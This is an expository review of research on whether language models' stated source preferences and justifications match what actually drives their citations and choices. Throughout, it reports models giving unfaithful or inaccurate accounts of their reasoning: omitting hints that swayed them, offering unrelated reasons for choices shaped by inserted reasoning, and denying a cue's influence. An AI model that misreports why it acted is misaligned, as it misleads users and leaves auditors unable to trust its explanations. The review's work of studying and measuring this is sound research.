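Suppose a model learned in training that a particular weed is best treated in autumn. It writes this and links to a lawn-care company's page with the same advice. The explanation "I cited the page because it says to treat the weed in autumn" could be faithful as an account of why the model added the link, but the user would probably think the advice came from the page.

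In the earlier groundskeeper example, deleting the author's biography would test only whether the biography affects the link. Even a large effect wouldn't show that the model trusted the expert when it wrote the advice. To find out whether the advice depends on the page, a researcher would have to change the season that the page recommends.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that models should list their own memory as a source when they use it. Qwen2.5-14B did something similar without being asked in about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' cases. It repeated the altered value but also gave the one it remembered and said that the source looked wrong. In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025) instead calculate citations from the model's internal scores for each document as it writes.

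## Do a model's general views on good sources predict its choices?

A model's general views about sources are useful to a publisher only if they predict how it treats particular sources. Two research teams have tested this, though not with citations. Each team asked models which sources are better and then had the same models make choices. In one study the models decided which of two conflicting facts to accept, and in the other they picked one of two nearly identical texts.

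### Which of two facts a model accepts

Schuster and colleagues made their 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts by changing one detail at a time in profiles of 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things. One pair gives a woman called Sarah Kim two dates of birth, ten months apart. The model sees two tables that differ only in the changed detail and answers a multiple-choice question about that detail. Each table can name an invented source, such as a town's civil registry or a social media account with a random username. When the researchers left the sources out, the 13 models chose the altered detail 49% to 54% of the time, so it was about as plausible as the original.

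The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer, first without source labels and then with them:

source preference = P(answer A, with labels) − P(answer A, without labels)

Suppose a model gives the earlier birth date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 60% when the earlier date comes from the registry and the later one from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any preference for one date that is unrelated to the sources. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the pairs.

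All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one marked as having none. Eleven also preferred both kinds of institution (governments and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (named people and social media users). The models' combined order was government, newspaper, then individuals. Rewording the instructions did not change this order, and 11 models kept their own order when they could also answer that the question was impossible to settle.

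Within each type of source, the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The same numbers had no effect when the researchers labelled them as article IDs, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to large numbers. Academic titles had only a weak effect, although a model might mention them when asked what makes a source credible.

### Asking the same models directly

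Schuster and colleagues then showed the models pairs of sources with no facts attached and asked which was more credible. They used 15 contrasts, such as government against newspaper or older people against younger ones. With 13 models, this gave 195 cases for comparing a model's answer with its behaviour.

In 139 cases (71%), the model's preference in its direct answers was in the same direction as in its choices but significantly stronger. In 38 cases (19%), the two preferences were both significant but in opposite directions. The remaining 18 cases fit neither description. Someone who relied on the direct answers would usually guess the direction of a model's preference correctly, but would get it backwards about one time in five.

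The reversals tended to occur where a model's choices were unusual. Only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured facts from younger people over facts from older people, yet both models' direct answers favoured older people. As a result, agreement between models was higher for their direct answers (0.77) than for their choices (0.59), on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

This suggests that a direct question mostly elicits a conventional opinion about credible sources, which most models share. Direct questions are therefore less useful to an auditor looking for a model with an unusual bias, since that model may well give the same conventional answer.

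The tasks probably explain part of the difference in strength. A model asked about credibility has only the two sources to consider, while a model choosing between facts can also be swayed by which table comes first. Models with a stronger bias towards one position tended to have weaker source preferences, so Schuster and colleagues think their method underestimates the preferences in the models' choices.

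Some of the disagreement may also be reasonable. The direct questions didn't mention a subject, but the facts included things like a person's eye colour or a building's capacity. A model could rate professors as more credible in general but give a professor no extra weight on eye colour, without contradicting itself.

### The effect of repetition

Asking a model directly about sources also misses influences unrelated to who the sources are. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting versions from a government agency and social media users, the source types the models trusted most and least, and varied how often the users' version appeared.

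| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in preference | Version the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables from the same user | 30 points | Social media |
| Two tables from different users | 34 points | Social media |
| One table naming two users | 6 points | Government |

The models responded mainly to how often the table's text appeared. Repeating one user's table had nearly as much effect as adding a separate table from a second user, even though only the second user provides any extra evidence. Repeating the table also had far more effect than adding a second user's name to a single table.

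Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore their original order. Training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with and without repeated tables worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 78% in the comparison between government and social media sources.

Web searches often return several pages that copy the same press release or news agency story. If a model behaved the same way with these pages, it could say it trusts official sources most, and prefer them in a one-to-one comparison, but still follow the copies.

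### Choosing between articles, papers and shops

Khan and colleagues asked twelve models to compare pairs of real sources: news outlets on journalistic standards, publication venues on the quality of their papers, and online shops on reliability. They then measured the models' preferences indirectly by attaching the same names to content. The models chose between two versions of a news story, two paraphrases of a research abstract, or two listings for an identical product. The content was equivalent, so if a source won more than half of its comparisons, its name must have been the reason.

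Agreement between the direct and indirect rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, varied widely by model and type of source. Both tests of news outlets asked about journalistic standards, so using the same criterion was not enough to make the rankings agree. Khan and colleagues conclude that people should test a model's preferences in conditions close to real use.

The models' preferences were also much more pronounced when the researchers asked about them directly. If a model always followed a strict ranking of the sources, their win rates would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. For news outlets of different political leanings, the standard deviation was 29.0 points in GPT-4.1 Mini's direct answers and 18.1 points in its choices between articles. Win rates were more spread out in the direct answers for 43 of the 48 combinations of model and source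 set.

Ministral 8B is the most striking case. Its direct answers put 70 shops in an almost strict order (28.8 points), but its choices between products barely distinguished the shops (0.4 points).

Khan and colleagues set the temperature to zero and required the models to choose, so a source that a model only slightly preferred could win every comparison. A spread of 29 points therefore shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one. A spread near zero can also hide other behaviour, such as always picking the first listing. If Ministral did that, each shop would win half of its comparisons because the researchers balanced the order.

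A general ranking also doesn't show how a model's preferences vary by subject. When models picked papers for a university seminar, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers. Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. These preferences are sensible, but a publisher would miss them by asking only whether a model rated the journal highly.

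The model also has to recognise the source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when shown the service's name, but only 53% of the time when shown its handle on X.

### Credentials and instructions

In another test, Khan and colleagues replaced source names with credentials. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but favoured those with more when choosing between articles. A publisher who relied on the direct answer would conclude that a large following was a disadvantage.

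The models were much more consistent about the h5-index, a citation measure for journals and conferences. It is the largest number h such that h of a venue's articles from the past five years have at least h citations each. All the models favoured higher values, both when asked directly and when choosing papers.

The difference may arise because the h5-index is a conventional measure of academic standing, while popularity is a poor reason to trust a news outlet. A model might deny that followers matter and still respond to them. This is a guess, but other results also suggest that popularity influences models more than it should. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 13 models in 670,000 trials, the models adjusted their beliefs more for a source's popularity than for its reliability, although both effects were small.

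Khan and colleagues also tested whether models could set their preferences aside when told to. They collected coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents an article from the left, the centre and the right on each event. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. This was partly due to the outlets' names, because swapping the names between articles changed which articles the models selected. The researchers then told the models to ignore their preconceptions about news sources and judge only the article's quality. This made little difference, and some models selected left-leaning and centrist articles even more often.

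Instructions to pay attention to something worked better than instructions to ignore it. When GPT-4.1 Nano chose between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. Developers may therefore find it easier to give a model a new criterion than to remove an old one. If a model has been told to ignore the outlet and says that it does, it may be wrong.

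### Preferences and behaviour outside citation

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how far models' stated preferences carry over into other kinds of behaviour. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients. The models also ranked 36 of these recipients in a single list, and the two methods gave very similar orders (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92).

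In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which recipients a user should donate to. The advice closely matched the models' stated preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 between recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The preferences were much worse at predicting how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. One of the two that improved answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools and web searches, but they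 ran too few trials to rule out a small one.

Preferences predicted donation advice very well, which is unsurprising because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their own preferences. In the reading task, a model's preference for a charity doesn't affect which answer is right.

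Citing falls in between, because the model's view of a source is relevant but the page also has to answer the question. Stated preferences therefore probably predict what a model recommends reading better than they predict the links in a finished answer, but none of these studies tested this.

### Knowing which source is better and using it

Most of the models that Schuster and Khan tested are small, and all date from 2024 or 2025. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found that only some newer models act more consistently on what they know about sources.

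The researchers wrote fictional scenarios in which two observers disagree about something, such as where an object is. One observer's earlier reports had been right seven times out of eight, and the other's four times out of eight. In one request, the model said which observer had the better record. In a separate request, it chose which report to believe. They then swapped the records, kept everything else the same, and measured how far the model's choices moved towards the observer who now had the better record. Eight of the 13 models identified the better record at least 98.8% of the time.

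| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

GPT-6 Sol always followed the observer with the better track record, while Qwen3.8-27B ignored track records and GPT-5.4 mostly ignored them. In another part of the study, whether reports came from separate pieces of evidence or the same one shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. If GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 both said they relied on a source's track record, the statement would be accurate for GPT-6 Sol but misleading for GPT-5.4. An auditor couldn't tell the two apart by asking which observer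 was more reliable, because both always answered correctly.

This shows that a model can judge a source correctly without that judgement affecting its choice. It is not quite a test of stated criteria, because the researchers asked the models to compare two records rather than to say whether records matter.

Repetition had less influence here than in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. Repeating a report changed choices by seven points or less in nine of the eleven models with published results. It changed them by 17 points in Claude Opus 4.7 and by 23 points in the opposite direction in GPT-6 Sol. Newer models may be less easily swayed by copies, or the results may differ because Schuster and colleagues repeated a whole table, while this experiment repeated a report within a longer scenario.

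Zhang and colleagues also got some models to use information they already had. When they restated the relevant facts in plain prose, the effect of swapping the records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26. When they organised the facts by source and added a general rule for weighing evidence, it rose to 64. The effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed. Asking a model about its criteria just before it chooses could have a similar effect, which is another reason to ask in a separate conversation.

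### What nobody has tested yet

No published study appears to have asked a deployed answer engine for its criteria and then checked them against the same engine's citations. Schuster, Khan and their colleagues did not ask models to rank accuracy, credentials and recency, which would be closer to what publishers want to know. If their results carry over, an engine's stated preferences would usually be in the same direction as its actual ones but stronger, and would sometimes be the opposite. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the mismatch would depend heavily on the model.

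The citation data for such a study already exist. When Chen and Koudas asked about US home internet, for example, 64% of ChatGPT's citations and 17% of Gemini's went to internet providers' websites. A researcher could ask both engines whether they would rather cite a provider or an independent reviewer. If both chose the reviewer, Gemini's citations would fit its answer much better than ChatGPT's would. The researcher would still need to know which pages each engine had retrieved.

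## When a model justifies one choice, does it name what moved it?

Several teams have compared models' justifications for particular choices with what changed those choices, though none studied citations in a finished answer. In the closest experiment, models recommended academic papers.

### Papers with swapped credentials

Jinadu and colleagues gave their eight models 250 queries on 25 topics. Each time, the model recommended one of ten papers and justified the choice in two or three sentences.

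One condition swapped the credentials of papers of high and low standing. For a query about sentiment analysis, a paper with 767 citations from a leading conference was given the credentials of a paper with 60 citations from a little-known journal, and vice versa. Another condition inflated the credentials of mid-ranking papers, for example by multiplying their citation counts by three to five and giving their authors h-indices (a measure of how often other researchers cite them) of 50 to 80.

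The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases after a swap and 21.7% after inflation. The table also gives the share of each model's justifications in which the researchers' word search found a mention of authority.

| Model | Changed after swap | Changed after inflation | Justifications mentioning authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 17.5% |
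| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 15.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 34.6% |

### How much of the change is due to prestige

Some of these changes are probably noise, since the researchers ran each prompt only once. Based on the inflation condition, a rough upper limit for this noise is probably 21.7% of recommendations overall, or about 12% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Noise would affect the swap and inflation conditions about equally, so it can't explain why swaps changed so many more recommendations.

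The direction of the changes is harder to interpret. Jinadu and colleagues combined each paper's credentials into a single score, and only 40.9% of the changes after a swap went to a paper with a higher score. Whether this is evidence against a preference for prestige depends on how they scored the paper that the model abandoned, which they don't make clear. Suppose a model recommends the conference paper, then drops it when it carries the obscure journal's details. If the abandoned paper keeps its original score, almost any replacement will count as a move down, even though the loss of prestige caused the change.

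The same ambiguity affects the result for inflated papers, where 68.2% of changes went to a higher score. Inflation raises some candidates' scores, so a new choice made at random could also tend to score higher than the old one. Jinadu and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as direct evidence that prestige attracts the models.

A better test is to compare the models' recommendations overall. Top-tier papers received 52.1% of recommendations with their own details and 32.5% with swapped ones, while the share for low-tier papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Rerunning an unchanged prompt would alter individual recommendations but leave these shares about the same. The swap must therefore have changed at least about a fifth of the recommendations, which is the study's best-supported result.

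The evidence that inflated credentials make models more likely to choose a paper is much weaker. The models chose inflated papers 27.1% of the time, or 1.06 times as often as a random pick would. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio was 0.92. These two models may have chosen the same papers even less often before the credentials were inflated, so the ratio doesn't show that inflation made them less likely to choose a paper. Mid-tier papers as a whole rose only from 20.8% to 22.8% of recommendations.

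These figures are also inconsistent. If the inflated papers were all mid-tier, they couldn't have received 27.1% of recommendations when the whole tier received 22.8%. According to the text, each list had one inflated paper, but one paper in a list of ten would have a 10% chance of being picked at random, not the 25.6% that the researchers use.

### Fewer mentions of authority, but similar choices

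Jinadu and colleagues also tested two instructions to ignore prestige. The milder one told models not to consider authors' fame, institutions, h-indices or citation counts. The stronger one added venues to the list and told them to judge only the abstract.

| Instruction | Justifications mentioning authority | Changed after swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Milder | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Stronger | 7.6% | 31.4% |

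With the stronger instruction, mentions of authority fell by about three quarters, while changes in choice after a swap fell by less than a third. Jinadu and colleagues call this a "say-do gap" and suggest that training has affected what models say more than how they choose.

However, the prompts also told the models what to write. The milder one asked for a justification "focusing only on technical merit", and the stronger one asked for one based exclusively on the abstract. A model that followed these instructions would stop mentioning citation counts whether or not they still influenced its choice. To separate the effect on the choice from the effect on the explanation, the researchers could have told models to ignore prestige when choosing but let them explain the choice in any terms.

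Rerun noise probably exaggerates the gap too, because telling a model to ignore prestige won't stop it from varying between runs. The stronger instruction barely reduced changes after credentials were inflated, from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions don't help models resist inflated credentials, but the small drop is also consistent with most of those changes being noise. In that case, swaps would have caused roughly 22 points of change without the instruction and 10 with it, a fall of more than half. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that subtracting noise like this is unreliable, so the calculation shows only that the real gap could be much smaller than reported.

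The milder instruction provides better evidence of a gap. Mentions fell by more than half, but changes after a swap fell by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. An auditor who counted mentions would wrongly conclude that the instruction had solved much of the problem. The instruction may have failed partly because it didn't mention venues, which were the strongest influence in a pilot with three small models.

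The justifications were somewhat informative, since models that mentioned authority more often also tended to change their recommendations more often after a swap (the rank correlation between those two columns of the first table is 0.81). Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the main exception. It mentioned authority twice as often as GPT-5.4 but was only slightly more affected by the swap.

The justifications were less informative about which credentials mattered. Citation counts made up 38.3% of the mentions and venues less than 3%, but in the pilot, venues had the most influence and citation counts ranked fourth of five. Most models in the main experiment were not in the pilot, so this comparison is only suggestive. The word search also counted words such as "impactful" and "recent", which a model could use without referring to prestige. These made up about two fifths of the mentions.

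### Labels on answers and stories

Marioriyad and colleagues had their six judge models compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and briefly explain each verdict. All six were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Besides dates, the researchers tested other invented labels, such as whether the author was educated, and swapped each pair of labels between the two texts.

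The shifts below are net shifts, as the paper's table captions say. Its methods section instead defines them as the share of verdicts that change, but some of the published values are negative, which a share can't be. In these results for stories, positive shifts favour the newer text or the educated author:

| Model | Shift from date | Date mentioned | Shift from education | Education mentioned |
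|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% | 19 points | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% | 35 points | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 points | 5% | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 points | 0% | 46 points | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's results for dates are the clearest case of unfaithful justification in these studies. A net shift of 71 points means that the winner depended on the date label in at least 71 of the 100 pairs, yet none of the model's justifications mentioned the date.

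When Gemma and Qwen judged factual answers, they mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their justifications, and it still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. Marioriyad and colleagues point out that acknowledging a label didn't stop it from influencing the verdict. That is a reason to worry about the verdicts, but the justifications were more faithful than the other models' because they named a factor that had an effect. When Gemma and Qwen judged stories, they almost never mentioned the date, but it influenced them about as much. So a model that is open about a factor in one task may not be open about it in another.

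Mentioning a factor doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either. Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its justifications for factual answers, but the ethnicity label shifted its verdicts by only three points, which could easily be chance. It never mentioned the author's age, which shifted its verdicts by 17 points. An auditor who relied on Qwen's justifications would investigate ethnicity and miss the larger effect of age.

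The prompt may have discouraged the models from mentioning labels. Its instructions for factual answers were to consider correctness and clarity and to explain why the chosen response was better. "It was written in 2025" is a strange reply to that request, even when it is the true explanation. Asking why an engine cited a page also invites reasons about the page's quality.

### Supplying what the model said was missing

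Models can also explain why they rejected a candidate. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested such explanations on six open-weight models. The models chose from four or six candidates, each with a short profile, to answer questions such as which of two films had a director who died later. They then named a candidate they had rejected and said what its profile lacked.

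According to Rastogi's automated check, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. A reader can catch this kind of false justification by looking at the source, without running an experiment.

When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked the question again in a new conversation. For example, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when the profile included a sentence saying the director died in 2010, but kept its original choice when the profile included an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. The added facts didn't have to be true, since the model's stated reason was only that the profile omitted them.

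In the first group of three models, adding the missing fact led the model to choose the rejected candidate in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. The difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.021), but across about 380 cases it amounted to only about five percentage points. The stated reasons had some connection to the choices, but addressing a model's objection usually didn't change its choice.

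This effect was not significant in three other models, or in the first three models when they chose from six candidates. Rastogi also warns that the added facts and the irrelevant sentences differed in other ways, including how naturally they fitted the profile.

The strongest result came from an edit unrelated to the stated reasons. With six candidates, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence either to the candidate the model had rejected or to one it hadn't mentioned. In 36 cases the model switched to the edited candidate only when it was the rejected one, and in 9 only when it was the unmentioned one. The rejected candidate was often the runner-up, which may have made the model more likely to switch to it. A researcher who adds an author biography to a page that narrowly missed being cited would therefore also need to try an irrelevant addition, to check whether the biography's content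 mattered.

Rastogi's study also shows that software can easily misread a model's choice. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, the first version of the program recorded the wrong choice, a candidate that the model had just rejected. With that error, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

Jinadu and colleagues' program has a similar weakness, because it treats the first number from 1 to 10 in a response as the recommended paper. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the first number could belong to a paper it later rejected. DeepSeek-R1's flip rates are therefore less trustworthy than those of the other models.

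### Reasons for preferring one of two equivalent texts

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open-weight models compare two summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, the same model wrote both summaries as paraphrases meant to have the same content. The judges could call a tie, but when the researchers asked directly for a verdict and a brief explanation, they almost always picked one summary and gave a reason, even when the summaries had no labels. Some of these preferences may have been genuine, since one paraphrase can read better than another.

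The researchers then labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. When they reversed the labels and later revealed the correct ones, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. The labels may have caused this, but being asked again may also have caused it. A control in which the judges reconsidered without new labels would help distinguish between these causes.

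Tapwal and colleagues also report that the judges' explanations changed when labels appeared, even when the verdict stayed the same. They give the average difference between explanations as 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, a difference of 0.75 means a similarity score of −0.5, which is implausible for two comments on the same pair of summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. Either way, the wording changed, but the reasons may have stayed the same.

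Another measure tests whether the explanations lean towards the description the label suggests. Neutral explanations should average about 0.5 on this measure, and the highest score for any judge was about 0.43. The study is therefore good evidence that small models justify preferences between nearly equivalent texts, but little evidence that labels change those justifications.

The judges did considerably better when they first wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes, and then gave a verdict. They called a tie in 82% to 94% of the unlabelled comparisons, and changed their verdicts after the correct labels appeared only 5% to 22% of the time. A developer could try the same with citations by having the model take notes on each candidate source before it chooses.

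### Silence and false denial

Suppose an answer engine cites a lawn-care page because of its recent date, but justifies the citation by saying that the page explains the treatment clearly. This justification omits the date. If the user then asks whether the date made a difference and the model says no, its answer is a false denial.

A short justification has to leave things out, and the model may have given the reason that seemed most useful. The user can still ask about the date. A false denial is worse than an omission because it misleads someone who has already asked the right question, and an auditor who hears it may stop investigating.

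Most of the evidence is about models failing to mention what influenced their answers. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave eleven models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a note that a usually correct user believes the answer is B. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of their step-by-step explanations. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3 235B, which had few trials. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning, a model built for web search, mentioned the hint in 8.0%. When Mehta asked the models directly whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time.

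Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The second answer is weak evidence for this, because a model can find the hint by rereading the question when asked about it. The 99.4% also covers only noticing the hint. A model can report seeing a date next to a page without reporting that the date affected its choice.

Telling the models in advance to report any hints raised mentions to 100%. But on questions without hints, Mehta counted false reports in 68.2% of responses. That number may be too high, because the search for mentions counted any response containing the word "hint". If Mehta used the same search for these questions, a response that said "I see no hints" would count as a false report.

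Models sometimes mention an influence in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the answer didn't. It was missing from both in only 11.8%. The study identified these references by keywords, so some may mention the hint without saying that it mattered. Still, a user who sees only the answer may be missing evidence that the developer has.

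A model may also give a reason other than the real one. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that told it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein, and explained why. The models usually complied. When asked why Einstein was missing, they often gave unrelated reasons, such as covering a range of scientific fields.

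When the inserted reason was absurd (hatred of humans), the models disclosed it in 1.0% to 17.9% of their replies. When it was plausible, the rates were 14.2% for Qwen3 8B, 35.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 70.9% for Qwen3 235B. DeepSeek-R1's rate is probably too low. Judging by the number of follow-up questions, Hao and colleagues asked one about every list, including the 44% in which DeepSeek-R1 had kept the obvious choice despite the plausible reason. If all its disclosures came from the other lists, it disclosed the reason in about 63% of them.

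*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested denial more directly. Models chose which of two groups of people to save, or answered questions from a test of social bias. The prompt sometimes included a cue, such as a remark that people tend to prefer saving the elderly. Cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 points on average, while rerunning prompts without a cue shifted them by only 1 to 2.5 points. Some cues pushed choices away from the option they favored.

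The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both with reasoning turned off, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. In conditions where a cue had backfired, 78% of replies correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Nearly all of these trials came from GPT-5.2.

This doesn't mean that 78% of the replies were false, because Blandfort and colleagues established only that the cue shifted choices across a whole condition, and most of the individual choices might have been the same without it. In one example, GPT-5.2 denied that the remark about the elderly had affected it and said it had simply saved three people instead of two. It may well have made that choice anyway. If a cue changes 20% of choices, a model that always denies its influence will be right 80% of the time. To show that a particular denial is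 false, a researcher would have to repeat the choice many times with and without the cue.

In the social-bias test, GPT-5.2 admitted being influenced in 79% of trials where the cue had shifted choices in the intended direction, but in only 25% of trials where the cue had shifted them the opposite way. This gap is suspicious because the cue affected choices in both cases. The model may have compared its answer with the cue and reported an influence when the two matched, which anyone reading the conversation could do.

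## Can a model report the weights behind its own choices?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew that a feature had affected some of a model's choices but not how much weight the model gave it. In a few recent studies, researchers either trained known weights into a model or estimated its weights from a large number of choices, then asked the model to report those weights and scored its answer. The choices were between things like drugs, flats and software, not web pages.

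### Naming the attribute that mattered most

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B choose between two options described by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. When the options were drugs, for example, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute. The model gave its choice and named one attribute as having mattered most.

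The researchers fitted a regression to each model's choices on 400 problems. The regression gives every attribute a weight, and an attribute's contribution to a particular choice is

contribution = weight × (level in option A − level in option B),

where low, medium and high count as −1, 0 and 1. Suppose a model's weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.9 for safety. If option A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety 1.8. Safety is then the main driver of this choice, even though efficacy has the larger weight in general.

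On 100 new problems, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, so the choices followed a fairly stable pattern. The attribute the model named matched the main driver 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on public policies when it reasoned for longer.

The 61.0% match rate is hard to interpret. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its main driver favours the option the model rejected, so the model's answer almost can't match. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices would be 76%. But the chosen option is often better on only one or two attributes, which makes the main driver easy to guess. If the attribute levels were drawn evenly, someone who knew the choice and picked at random among the attributes in its favour would name the main driver at least 59% of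 the time. So the models' answers may not reflect much knowledge of their own weights.

Freedman and Toni also tested cases where the model and the regression disagreed. In 314 of these, they removed the information about one attribute from both options. Removing the attribute that the regression identified as the main driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. Some choices would have changed on a rerun anyway, but that should affect both figures about equally. So the regression was, on average, the better guide to what drove the choices, though the attribute the model named often mattered too.

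In new conversations, the researchers had the models score how decisive each attribute was, and the highest-scoring attribute matched the main driver 61.3% of the time. The scores were more consistent across versions of the same problem than the direct answers, but no more accurate. If an auditor gets the same explanation every time, that isn't evidence that it is right.

### Weights that researchers trained in

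In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made up 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, showing which option the character picked but never the weights. The models could not guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

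To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making the same kind of choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not work out their weights from their earlier choices, because those were not in the conversation.

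The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the recovered ones.

| Model being asked | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, though that is much more than the original model's reports accounted for. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models could not simply repeat numbers from training. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

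This training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. When the models chose for 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is closer to citation, since a model's preferences among sources also come from its ordinary training. But common sense can again help a model report accurately. A model that assumes people like quiet flats will choose quiet flats and report that quiet matters, and another model might well report the same.

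Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models used introspection to find the weights behind their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about each character's preferences, which the model could later retrieve without monitoring how it makes the decision.

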